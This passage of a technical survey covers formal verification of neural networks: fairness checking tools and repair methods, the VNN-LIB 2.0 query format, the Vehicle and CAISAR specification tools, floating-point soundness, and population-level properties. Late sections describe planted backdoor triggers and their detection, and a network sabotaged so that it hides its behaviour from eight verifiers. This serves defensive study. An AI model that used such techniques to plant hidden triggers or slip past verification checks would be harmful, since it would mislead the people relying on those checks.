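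Libra slows down sharply as networks grow. On Adult, a data set of US census records for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, it analysed the whole input space for a network with 10 hidden neurons. In about 13 hours, it analysed at most 37 percent of the space for a network with 40 neurons and at most 50 percent for one with 45. These percentages include regions where Libra found bias, so they do not measure how much of the space was proved fair. Restricting the input space made the analysis much easier. For a network with 1,280 neurons, Libra covered 99.9 percent of a region limited to single, white, privately employed blue-collar workers up to the age of about 53.

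Biswas and Rajan built Fairify around two copies of the network and a general-purpose logic solver. On the original networks, the solver settled only one of 25 in 30 hours. Fairify splits the inputs into up to 16,000 boxes and removes the neurons that are always inactive in each box. It found a counterexample for 19 of the 25 within 30 minutes and for three more when allowed an hour. It proved none of the 25 fair for all inputs. When the solver runs out of time on a box, Fairify also removes neurons that are almost always inactive. Some of its proofs for single boxes therefore apply only to the smaller network, which the developer would have to deploy in place of the original.

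Kim and colleagues' FairQuant reports how much of the input space is fair. It bounds the scores of the two groups over a box of non-sensitive inputs and compares both ranges with the threshold. In the running example it would proceed as follows:

| Merit | Score if x2 = 0 | Score if x2 = 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 | undecided, so split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | fair |
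| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | undecided, so split |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.25 | unfair |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.25 to 1.5 | undecided, so split |

Each further split halves the undecided part. With the settings in Kim and colleagues' experiments, FairQuant would stop after 15 splits with about 0.003 percent undecided.

Because FairQuant bounds the two groups separately, a box that contains both approved and refused applicants from the same group stays undecided, even if the network ignores the sensitive attribute. These undecided boxes form a strip along the decision boundary, which FairQuant can shrink but cannot remove when the inputs are continuous.

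Kim and colleagues compared the two tools on 32 networks with a limit of 30 minutes each. Besides Adult, they used Bank Marketing (whether a client will take out a term deposit), German Credit (credit risk) and COMPAS (whether a defendant will reoffend).

| Data set | Networks | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Proved fair by Fairify | Proved fair by FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 16 | 18 to 300 | 1 to 77% | 84 to 96% |
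| German Credit | 5 | 20 | 9 to 124 | 0 to 99% | 33 to 99.8% |
| Adult | 12 | 13 | 10 to 200 | 0 to 0.6% | 19 to 91% |
| COMPAS | 7 | 6 | 24 to 10,000 | 0 to 80% | 97 to 98% |

FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks, so none of them passes the flip test on every input. α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples within seconds when Kim and colleagues gave it two copies of a network, but it does not measure how widespread the violations are.

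The COMPAS network has 10,000 neurons, but its input space is small enough to check exhaustively. Each counterexample accounts for 0.16 percent of that space, which implies that the non-sensitive attributes have only 625 combinations. Running the network 1,250 times, twice per combination, would have covered every case. The Adult networks are a better test of scale, and FairQuant's lowest share, 19 percent, came from one with only 128 hidden neurons.

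Benussi and colleagues compute an upper limit on how much the score can differ between similar people anywhere in the input space. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver maintains an upper and a lower limit as it runs, so stopping it early still gives a valid guarantee.

### Shares of inputs and shares of people

A percentage of the input space counts every possible combination of attributes equally, but real people are not evenly distributed across those combinations. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* that changing a person's age could alter their COMPAS network's prediction for 45 percent of real records but only 11 percent of random inputs. On German Credit, changing a person's sex could alter the prediction for 2.6 percent of real records and 7.4 percent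 of random inputs. A certified percentage can therefore make a network look several times fairer or less fair than it is for the people it is used on.

One of Fairify's counterexamples concerns two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. It disproves the specification, but a developer may reasonably want to know whether race also changes the result for more typical applicants. Biswas and Rajan's "targeted" version of the rule helps by adding limits on the other attributes, such as an age range or a minimum level of education. Each limit is a linear inequality, so the pre-condition stays convex.

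### Training and repairing networks for fairness

Verification kept showing that trained networks were unfair, so several groups changed the training. Khedr and Shoukry add a penalty based on an upper bound on the largest score difference in the product network. After training, they run a complete verifier on each combination of categories. The table gives flip test results for networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons. The Law School dataset records whether students passed the bar exam.

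| Data set | Pieces proved fair, ordinary training | With the penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8% | 97.9% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| German Credit | 14.8% | 92.6% | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| COMPAS | 47.2% | 100% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| Law School | 34.2% | 70.1% | 87.6% | 84.9% |

They also tried the version in which numerical attributes may differ slightly, and proved all pieces fair for an Adult network with 82.3 percent accuracy. If the verifier treated those attributes as continuous, the stepping argument implies that this network gives the same decision to everyone with the same categories, whatever their age or working hours. The network is still fairly accurate, which suggests that categories such as occupation carry most of the information in this data set.

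Checking only the neighbourhoods of training records can be misleading. At one tolerance, Khedr and Shoukry found no violation near any training record in the Adult dataset, but could prove only 66 percent of the pieces of the input space fair.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to avoid verifying the trained network at all. They begin with a network whose weights are random and close to zero. Such networks are easy to check, and Fairify proved the starting network for each of six data sets fair in 2 to 38 minutes. During training, they replace each person's sensitive attribute with a random other value some of the time. If the attribute has two values, the true one survives with probability

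e^γ / (e^γ + 1)

The value of γ is chosen so that the expected changes to certain weights cancel out across the values of the attribute. The network should then not learn to use the attribute from these updates.

None of the trained networks changed its decision on any test record when the sensitive attribute changed. The next table compares them with ordinary training and with Benussi and colleagues' method, as Zhang and Sun ran it. Each cell gives the share of test records that pass the flip test, followed by the accuracy. The Health dataset contains insurance claims for predicting mortality.

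| Data set and attribute | Ordinary training | Benussi and colleagues | Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 96.6%, 83.3% | 99.2%, 78.2% | 100%, 83.2% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.1%, 72.5% | 95.7%, 56.0% | 100%, 67.8% |
| Health, sex | 64.1%, 80.7% | 96.6%, 70.1% | 100%, 80.7% |
| Law School, sex | 25.6%, 84.4% | 98.6%, 75.7% | 100%, 84.4% |

These results are strong, and the method adds only about 2 percent to training time. The comparison is slightly unfair to Benussi and colleagues, because their method limits changes in score and is not directly designed to produce equal decisions.

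Zhang and Sun also state that training preserves fairness for every possible input, but their argument does not establish this. In their theorem, the network is only "expected" to remain fair after an update, because random deviations average out, whereas a developer deploys one network with particular deviations. They also reason about equal scores in their proof, although Fairify had confirmed only that the starting networks made equal decisions. They did not run a verifier on the trained networks. Their test results are still good statistical evidence. With no failures among the 6,512 test records for Adult, the true failure rate for similar people is probably below 0.05 percent.

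Ma and colleagues' ProF repairs a trained network. It puts a box around each of 100 training records. Within each box, the sensitive attribute can take any value and, if the user wishes, the other attributes can vary slightly. ProF first adjusts the early layers so that the inputs in each box produce similar values in the second-to-last layer. Then it looks for the smallest change to the last layer that gives all the inputs in each box the same decision. Each box must be either all approved or all refused, which is a choice between two convex constraints, so ProF gives each box a variable that must be 0 or 1 and solves a mixed-integer linear programme.

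The repaired network provably treats everyone in those 100 boxes consistently. Outside the boxes, Ma and colleagues could only measure the effect. Across nine combinations of data set and attribute, the average share of records that failed the flip test fell from 10.6 to 0.4 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the best earlier method. Accuracy dropped by 2.3 percentage points on average, and a repair took about 18 seconds.

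### Objections to the flip test

A network that never receives the sensitive attribute automatically passes the flip test. Conversely, if a network passes everywhere, the developer could set x2 to 0 for every applicant without changing any decision. The test therefore guarantees the same thing as withholding the attribute, a policy known as fairness through unawareness. This makes a network trained without the attribute the obvious baseline for certified training, but Zhang and Sun do not include one.

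*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, a survey from 2024, calls this notion of fairness too permissive, because other attributes can stand in for the missing one. Suppose we replace x2 in the running example with a postcode indicator that matches it for 90 percent of people. At a merit of 0.3, the network now approves 90 percent of the people with x2 = 1 and 10 percent of those with x2 = 0, yet it passes the flip test on x2 because x2 is no longer an input.

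Urban and colleagues address this by treating the proxy as sensitive too. A flip test on the postcode indicator then finds a counterexample in the pair (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 1). This works if someone can identify the proxies and none of them is needed for a legitimate purpose. It is less convincing when many attributes each carry a little of the information, because treating them all as sensitive would leave the network little to use.

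The test can also forbid differences that people consider justified. Urban and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers age only above some limit, where it becomes less willing to approve large loans. A developer can exclude that case from the pre-condition. Libra reports where decisions depend on age, and people then judge whether that dependence is justified.

A network can treat similar people equally and still treat them badly. In the running example, setting x2 to 0 for everyone refuses all applicants with a merit below 0.5, while setting it to 1 approves everyone, including applicants with no merit. Both policies satisfy the fairness rule, and so does refusing everybody. Khedr and Shoukry reported how often each network gives a positive answer, so that readers could spot one that had become fair by always answering the same way. A second specification can also rule out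 blanket refusal. The running example satisfies one such specification, "approve everyone with a merit of at least 0.5". But somebody then has to define a good decision, which the rule about pairs was supposed to make unnecessary.

Underrepresentation causes a related failure. Urban and colleagues point out that a credit network trained on data with few women is likely to be less accurate for them. The flip test compares a woman with a man whose other attributes are identical, so it cannot detect that the network is wrong about both, or that such profiles are much more common among women.

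A better metric could address several of these complaints, but the moral disagreement is about the metric itself. Dwork and colleagues assume that a metric is available. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks where it should come from and mentions a human arbiter as one possible source. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) also accepts that a metric may need human input, but sees an advantage in how the definition keeps the metric separate from everything else. People who disagree about whether coaching should count can argue about one number in a matrix, and a verifier can recheck the network with whichever value they choose.

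The flip test leaves out the metric but has the same problem, because it assumes that any difference in another attribute, however small, can justify a different decision, and that no difference in circumstances ever calls for a correction. The choice of metric also affects groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition guarantees similar approval rates for two groups only if the metric places the groups close together. A metric that counts every effect of past disadvantage as a real difference in merit will place them far apart.

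## Writing a specification in a format that tools can read

To check a specification, a verifier normally needs one file containing the trained network and another containing a query, which is a list of constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Queries are easy to get wrong because they describe a counterexample to the property rather than the property itself.

### From a property to a query

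The verifier searches for an input that satisfies every constraint in the query. If it finds one, it returns "satisfiable" and the input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, it returns "unsatisfiable", which means the property holds.

Since a counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y, the writer copies the pre-condition into the query unchanged and negates only the post-condition. Negation turns ≤ into > and ≥ into <, and it swaps "and" with "or". For the claim that f stays between 0 and 2 on the square, the query is

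0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and (f < 0 or f > 2)

This query is unsatisfiable, as it should be.

Users of the standard format have to do this negation by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues count as a shortcoming. The table shows what can go wrong, using the false claim that f stays between 0 and 1 on the square as an example.

| What the writer does | Output constraint in the query | Answer | What the answer seems to mean |
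|---|---|---|---|
| Negates correctly | f < 0 or f > 1 | satisfiable, for example at (1, 0) | the claim is false, which is right |
| Forgets to negate | f ≥ 0 and f ≤ 1 | satisfiable, for example at (0, 0) | the claim is false, but this "counterexample" obeys it |
| Reverses the inequalities but keeps "and" | f < 0 and f > 1 | unsatisfiable | the claim is true |

The last mistake is the most dangerous because it makes the query unsatisfiable for every network, since no number is both below 0 and above 1. Forgetting to negate the claim can also produce a false proof. For example, the claim f ≥ 3 is false at every point of the square, so a query that asks for f ≥ 3 is unsatisfiable, and a careless reader would take that as a proof of the claim. Writers can catch most such errors by first trying a claim they know to be false and by checking that every counterexample violates the original claim.

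### VNN-LIB 1.0 and its faults

VNN-COMP has used a query format called VNN-LIB since 2021. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) explains that the format combines two existing ones. The network comes as an ONNX file, which most machine learning software can produce. The constraints are written in the notation of SMT-LIB, a language for general-purpose logic solvers, with the operator first. If X_0 is the first input, x1 ≤ 1 becomes (<= X_0 1.0).

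Their example does not follow the competition's convention. A network for adaptive cruise control suggests an acceleration, which must lie between −3 and 1, and their constraints describe this safe range instead of its negation. A competition verifier would therefore report a counterexample as soon as it found an input that produces a safe acceleration. The sentence that explains the formula misstates the range as −1 to 3. No tool could catch this error, because both ranges are valid constraints.

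Roy and colleagues list four faults in version 1.0. It has no formal grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accept incompatible variants of the language. The format's description could also mislead developers. One notation gives each pixel of an image a single number. Demarchi and colleagues state that the pixels are numbered row by row, but their formula numbers them column by column. On a square image, a tool that followed the formula would apply each pixel's limits to the pixel mirrored across the main diagonal.

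Version 1.0 also allows only one network, with one input and one output. To check a flip test, a user must first merge two copies of the network into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the solver then cannot share bounds between the copies, and that nobody deploys the merged file.

The third fault is that there is no way to specify in a query which kind of numbers the network computes with. The fourth is that nobody had defined exactly what mathematical problem a query represents. Without a definition, nobody can prove that a solver, or a program that writes queries, is correct.

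Another problem is that VNN-LIB specifications can be long. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property for a small image that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

### Version 2.0

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) announced the new version, which has a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent.

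ONNX has no precise definition either, which was an obstacle. Its documentation, for example, explains the convolution operator in one sentence without a formula. A working group has been trying to define a subset of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. Rather than wait, Roy and colleagues listed what VNN-LIB needs from a network format, such as its number types and the function each model computes. They defined the query language in terms of that list, so a change to ONNX does not require a new version of VNN-LIB.

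A version 2.0 query gives the version number, declares one or more networks, and then lists the constraints. Each declaration names the network's inputs and outputs and gives their number types and shapes. The user links each declared network to an ONNX file when starting the solver, rather than in the query, so the query still works after someone exports the network again with different internal names.

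A declaration can also name a hidden value, the output of a step inside the network. A query could then require an entry of an intermediate layer to be at least 0.5, which is useful for studying an encoder or an attention mechanism.

Properties that involve several networks can use two special declarations. "equal-to" means that two network declarations refer to the same model file. "isomorphic-to" means that two networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, for example before and after retraining. Either one signals to the solver that it may be able to transfer bounds from one network to the other.

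Isomorphic networks may use different number types, for example when one is a quantised version that computes with small integers. But both sides of a comparison must have the same type, so a query cannot directly compare an integer output with a floating-point one.

### The flip test as a query

The query below specifies a violation of the flip test in the running example, where two applicants with the same merit, x1, but different values of the sensitive attribute, x2, receive different decisions. Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x1 and X[1] is x2.

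```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (== U[0] X[0]))
(assert (== X[1] 0.0))
(assert (== U[1] 1.0))
(assert (or (and (< Y[0] 1.0) (>= V[0] 1.0))
            (and (>= Y[0] 1.0) (< V[0] 1.0))))
```

A complete file would also have the version number at the top. The first four constraints describe the allowed pairs, and the last describes the two ways the decisions can differ.

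The query is satisfiable. One solution is the pair from the previous section, X = (0.3, 0) and U = (0.3, 1), with scores of 0.6 and 1.3. If we raise the lower limit on X[0] from 0.0 to 0.5, the query becomes unsatisfiable, because the flip test holds for every merit in that range.

The second alternative in the last constraint never occurs here, because everyone with x2 = 1 scores at least 1. It should still be in the query, since without it a verifier would wrongly report that a network favouring applicants with x2 = 0 is fair.

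### Adoption in 2026

Every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version 2.0 specification, and some in the extended track had only that version. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools could handle most of these files and used version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they did not support. The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0 next year.

The new standard comes with ready-made parsers, which Daggitt found were between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. It also includes a common set of commands for running a verifier and finding out what it supports. A solver can therefore accept version 2.0 files without supporting every query the format can express, such as queries about several networks.

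### Vehicle: solving for the network's inputs

A VNN-LIB query can only mention values inside the network, which people rarely think in. Suppose the applicants in the running example take an exam marked out of 200, and the lender's software divides the mark m by 200 to get x1. The lender would naturally write the approval rule as

for all m from 100 to 200 and all x2 from 0 to 1, f(m/200, x2) ≥ 1

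Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between this rule and the network's inputs the embedding gap. The ACAS Xu rules had the same problem, because their limits were in feet and radians while the networks took normalised numbers as inputs.

Vehicle is a specification language in which a user can write such a rule directly, with "for all", named functions, and links to data sets. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe how it produces a query. For the exam rule, the steps are as follows:

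1. Negate the rule, which gives "there are an m from 100 to 200 and an x2 from 0 to 1 with f(m/200, x2) < 1".
2. Replace the call to f with an input X and an output Y, where X[0] = m/200 and X[1] = x2.
3. Solve these equations for the user's variables, which gives m = 200·X[0] and x2 = X[1].
4. Substitute the solutions into the other constraints, which become 100 ≤ 200·X[0] ≤ 200, 0 ≤ X[1] ≤ 1 and Y < 1.

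The query no longer contains m. If it is unsatisfiable, Vehicle reports that the rule holds. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into the user's variables, so the lender would see an exam mark instead of a value of x1.

Solving the equations is trivial here but can be slow for images. The standard method takes about n³ operations for n unknowns, or roughly 480 million for a 784-pixel image. Daggitt and colleagues save time by treating a whole image as one variable and separating the pixels only when a constraint requires it. In their tests, compilation time grew only in proportion to input size. Vehicle also checks for redundant copies of a network. One example applies the same network four times, but the constraints imply that three of the inputs are identical, so the final query needs only two copies.

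One property can require several queries. *Verifying a specification*, in the Vehicle manual, explains that an "and" inside a "for all" tends to increase their number, because negating the property turns the "and" into an "or". For the claim 0 ≤ f ≤ 2, one query would look for f < 0 and another for f > 2, and the claim holds only if both are unsatisfiable. Vehicle saves a plan for combining the answers. It also stores fingerprints of the network and data files, so a user can later check that a proof still refers to the current network.

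The Vehicle manual lists some restrictions. For example, Vehicle rejects rules that multiply two of the user's variables, and it can run only one verifier, Marabou, directly. Users can export VNN-LIB files for other verifiers.

### CAISAR: moving the specification into the network

CAISAR is built on Why3, a platform for verifying ordinary programs, and uses Why3's language, WhyML. It can send a specification to nine verification tools, including competition winners. It adds the conversion to the network instead of solving for the network's inputs. In the exam example, it would produce a new ONNX file that takes m, divides it by 200 and passes the result to the original layers.

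The same technique handles several networks at once. Alberti and colleagues give the example of a formula that feeds one network's output into another and adds the result to a third output. CAISAR turns the formula into a single network, and the verifier only has to check that its output is positive. Daggitt and colleagues prefer to leave the network unchanged, for the same reasons Roy and colleagues give against merging files.

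The extra layers also made verification harder. Alberti and colleagues tested one network for each of the ten ACAS Xu rules, first with normalised inputs and then with the conversion built in. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the rules on normalised inputs but only two with the conversion, and timed out on the rest. Another verifier, nnenum, settled all ten on normalised inputs and seven with the conversion, crashing on the other three.

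A third tool, the Python version of Marabou, reported counterexamples to three rules that it had proved on normalised inputs. It also rejected the normalised form of a fourth rule, which the main version of Marabou proved. Alberti and colleagues suspect that rounding caused this last disagreement, because CAISAR writes 64-bit numbers and the networks use 32-bit ones. They noticed these errors because CAISAR makes it easy to send one specification to several verifiers.

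A tool may be unable to check a property that is easy to write. Alberti and colleagues needed only a few lines of CAISAR to specify that two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.125, but every verifier they tried ran out of time.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so it can reach a different decision from the exact network that verifiers usually analyse. In the running example, 32-bit floating-point numbers can exactly represent the inputs x1 = 3/2^26 (about 0.000000045) and x2 = 1 − 1/2^24 (about 0.99999994). Their sum is slightly less than 1, so the exact network refuses the application. In 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to 1, so the deployed network approves it.

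The query above uses the type "real", which in VNN-LIB 2.0 explicitly permits the solver to reason about real numbers. By using it, the user accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed network. A user who writes "float32" instead asks about 32-bit arithmetic. Roy and colleagues included both types because rejecting every solver that uses real numbers would have excluded many existing tools.

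Even specifying "float32" does not fully determine the result, because it can depend on the order of operations. In float32, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 equals 1. ONNX does not fix the order, which can vary with the software, the hardware and the number of inputs that the network processes at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that someone can exploit this. They altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on how the computer did the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11 percent at another. They then ran eight verifiers on several such networks, and all eight missed the hidden behaviour in at least two, including one where it appeared whenever the precision changed. The eight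 included β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which the competition's winning tool builds on.

These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment does not show how often rounding breaks a proof about an ordinary network. It does show that a deployed network need not behave almost like the exact one. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still not be analysing the function that the deployed network computes. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound method will need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed precision and order of operations.

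### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to translate the network into a program and check it with software verifiers, which can model floating-point arithmetic exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 tasks written in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer to nearly every task in advance, often because they had designed the task to have that answer or had tried every input. With 15 minutes per task, the tools on average answered 11 percent of the tasks correctly and 3 percent incorrectly.

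| Software verifier | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 |

Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe. The tools did best on single layers, where they were right 42 percent of the time on average, compared with less than 10 percent for every category of complete networks. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 tasks correctly but gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114 tasks.

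Manino and colleagues also translated 208 problems from VNN-COMP for which verifiers had found counterexamples. In all but two, at least one counterexample still worked in the C program. This is reassuring about counterexamples to ordinary networks, but it does not test whether proofs still hold after translation.

Developers who cannot verify the code can still allow for rounding error. If they know that rounding never changes a margin by more than 0.001, they can use the verifier to prove that the margin is at least 0.001 instead of 0. This limit must hold for their own network and computer, since the altered networks show that no small limit works for every network and computer.

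Verifiers can also make rounding errors. Marabou can produce a certificate with its proof, and a simpler program checks the certificate. Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating-point numbers, but Cordeiro and colleagues describe a slower one that uses exact arithmetic. Checking a certificate can catch mistakes in the verifier, but not differences between the exact network and the deployed one.

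### Which counterexamples count

The running example shows why the 2026 competition stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. The claim f ≤ 2 is true on the square, but if x1 could exceed its limit by 0.0001, the input (1.0001, 0) would give f = 2.0002 and seem to refute the claim.

The organisers could not demand the same exactness for outputs, because two programs can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different results. So they ignore the output that a tool reports and run the network themselves, using a fixed version of the standard ONNX software on an ordinary processor. They allow a tolerance of 0.0001 only on this output.

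| Claim | Query looks for | Submitted input | Output | Treatment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f ≤ 1.99 | f > 1.99 | (1, 0) | 2 | valid counterexample |
| f ≤ 2 | f > 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | full points, but no effect on other tools |
| f ≤ 2 | f > 2 | (1.0001, 0) | 2.0002 | invalid, because the input lies outside the square |

A tool can therefore earn full points for rejecting a true claim, as in the second row, and another can earn the same points for proving it. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Standardizing the software makes the verdicts reproducible, but the reference output is rounded, and a counterexample very close to the limit might be valid on one computer and not on another.

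## Properties that do not fit the form

Every query in the standard format is a search for a point that satisfies a list of constraints. A single point cannot refute the claim that a lender approves men and women at similar rates, because its truth depends on how many applicants of each kind there are.

### Rates that depend on the population

Demographic parity, a common form of group fairness, requires similar approval rates for different groups. The running example, with merit x1 and sensitive attribute x2, approves everyone with x2 = 1 but requires a merit of at least 0.5 when x2 = 0. Suppose a lender uses it in two towns, under a rule that the groups' approval rates may differ by at most 20 percentage points.

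| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with x2 = 0 whose merit is at least 0.5 | 90% | 40% |
| Approval rate for x2 = 0 | 90% | 40% |
| Approval rate for x2 = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Gap | 10 points | 60 points |
| Rule | holds | broken |

Both towns have applicants at every level of merit, so the set X is the same for both. Any specification about X is therefore true in both towns or false in both.

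Failure rates also depend on the population. The gap rule, which requires f to stay outside the range 0.9 to 1.1, fails about 14.5 percent of the time if all inputs are equally likely, but never fails if every applicant has an x1 of at least 0.6.

Convex sets are still useful here, because a ReLU network's approved inputs form a union of polytopes. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, compute these polytopes for each group and derive three measures from them:

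- the volume of inputs that the network approves for one group but not the other, which requires no knowledge of the population
- the share of people in each group who are approved but would be refused if they belonged to the other group
- the difference in approval rates when the network applies one group's criteria to everybody, which can reveal that it relies on attributes correlated with the sensitive one

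In the running example, the first measure is 0.5, because the two groups' treatment differs for merits from 0 to 0.5. If 70 percent of the people with x2 = 1 have a merit of at least 0.5, the second measure is 30 percent in both towns, and the third is 20 percentage points in town A and 30 in town B. The formulas that Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues give for the last two measures do not quite match their verbal definitions, so implementations should be based on the verbal definitions.

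The method calculates a probability by dividing the input space into a grid, finding the volume of each polytope within each cell, and multiplying that volume by the cell's probability density. With 11 continuous inputs and ten intervals for each, the grid has 10^11 cells, so the method works only for a few continuous inputs. In 11 of the 16 trials, the fairest model by volume was also the fairest by the second measure. Volume is therefore a reasonable but not reliable guide when the population's distribution is unknown.

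Branch and bound can also put limits on a probability. Suppose all inputs in the square are equally likely and we want the probability of approval. The network approves the half where x1 ≥ 0.5 and refuses the quarter where both inputs are below 0.5. The remaining quarter is undecided, so the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Splitting the undecided quarter into four smaller squares narrows the range to between 0.5625 and 0.6875.

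*BaB-prob* (2025) applies branch and bound to probabilistic verification, but splits on the values that enter the activations. In the running example, one such split, on the sign of x1 − x2, is enough. The approved areas on the two sides are 0.375 and 0.25, which sum to exactly 0.625. Larger networks have many more pieces, and their volumes are hard to compute. Wurm expects the counting versions of ordinary verification problems to be complete for #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist rather than whether one exists.

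### One change that works on every input

An attacker who tampers with a network's training data can plant a backdoor, such as a small sticker that makes the network read any road sign as a speed limit. To ask whether a network has one is to ask whether

there is a trigger t such that for all x, the network gives x with t added the attacker's chosen class

In the running example, setting x2 to 1 is a trigger for approval, because f is then x1 + 1. We can check a given candidate trigger with an ordinary specification, but searching for one is difficult. If x2 can only be 0 or 1, there are two candidates, but a 5×5 patch of black and white pixels gives 2^25 candidates (about 34 million) in each position. To show that no trigger exists, a verifier must find, for every candidate, an input on which it fails, and each candidate may need a different input.

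Wurm proved that when triggers come from a finite set of values, deciding whether a network has a backdoor is complete for the class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, which orders problems by how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate. Checking robustness is co-NP-complete. So no method can always detect backdoors with a polynomial number of robustness checks unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

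Many detection tools search for triggers by gradient ascent, which treats a pixel that can only be black or white as if it could be any shade of grey. Wurm gives an example where this fails. The network's output is 1 when the trigger is 0 or 1 but falls to 0 when the trigger is 0.5, and the network predicts the attacker's class only if the output is below 0.5. The search therefore finds the trigger 0.5, which nobody could plant. As an alternative, Wurm cites a procedure by Pham and Sun that combines sampling with verification to certify the weaker claim that no trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate.

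A similar question for privacy is whether an observer who sees only the score can tell which group an applicant belongs to. They cannot do so with any precision if every applicant in each group has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same score. This condition is a "for all" followed by a "there exists". In the running example, people with x2 = 0 score between 0 and 2 and people with x2 = 1 score between 1 and 2, so an observer who sees a score below 1 knows that x2 = 0.

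An engineer can sometimes remove the "there exists" by supplying a formula for the counterpart. Suppose the lender considers only people with x2 = 0 whose merit is at least 0.5, so that scores in both groups run from 1 to 2. A person with merit x1 and x2 = 0 scores 2·x1, which is also the score of a person with merit 2·x1 − 1 and x2 = 1. The claim becomes

for all x1 from 0.5 to 1, f(x1, 0) = f(2·x1 − 1, 1)

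which a verifier can check with two copies of the network. This formula also pairs every person with x2 = 1 with someone in the other group. A poor choice of formula can make a true claim look false. Pairing people of equal merit, as the flip test does, gives scores up to 0.5 apart.

### Repairs and uncertain weights

Repairability also mixes the two quantifiers, since a network can be repaired if some choice of new weights satisfies the specification for every input. The running example fails the flip test, but changing one weight fixes it. If the first ReLU receives x1 + 0.5·x2 instead of x1 + x2, people with x2 = 1 score x1 + 0.5 and people with x2 = 0 still score 2·x1. Both groups then need a merit of at least 0.5 for approval.

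If that weight has to be a whole number, no value works. With 1 or more, the network approves everyone with x2 = 1. With 0, it approves them only if their merit is 1, and with a negative number it refuses them all. A tool that found 0.5 and then rounded it would undo the repair. Wurm makes the more general point that choosing weights from all real numbers is a different problem from choosing them from a finite list, and appears to be harder.

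Weights can also be uncertain after training. A fault can flip a bit in memory, and analogue chips store every weight with some error. An engineer might therefore require that the output be safe for all inputs and for all weights within their tolerances. This adds the weights' ranges to the input box, but the constraints are no longer linear because weights multiply the values that pass through the network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2. The pairs (0.8, 1.25) and (1.25, 0.8) both leave the input unchanged, but the pair halfway between them increases it by about 5 percent.

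Wurm shows how much harder it is to check a specification when the weights can vary, even for networks with no activation functions. Linear programming can check any specification with linear constraints if the weights are fixed, but when they can vary, asking whether some choice of weights and input breaks the specification is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Smaller tolerances do not make the problem easier, even if they shrink as the network grows. The proof uses weights that appear in two places in the network, as they do in convolutional layers, and Wurm leaves open whether the problem stays this hard when each weight appears only once.

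Interval bounds still give sound answers. In the running example, suppose each of the four first-layer weights can be off by 10 percent. Since the inputs are never negative, the highest score comes from the highest weights:

f ≤ 1.1·(x1 + x2) + ReLU(1.1·x1 − 0.9·x2) ≤ 2.4

The maximum occurs at (1, 1), so a 10 percent error in the weights can raise the highest possible score by 20 percent. In deeper networks, the worst weights are harder to find and interval bounds become loose, so a verifier has to split the weight ranges as well as the input ranges.

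### Letting a generator define the images

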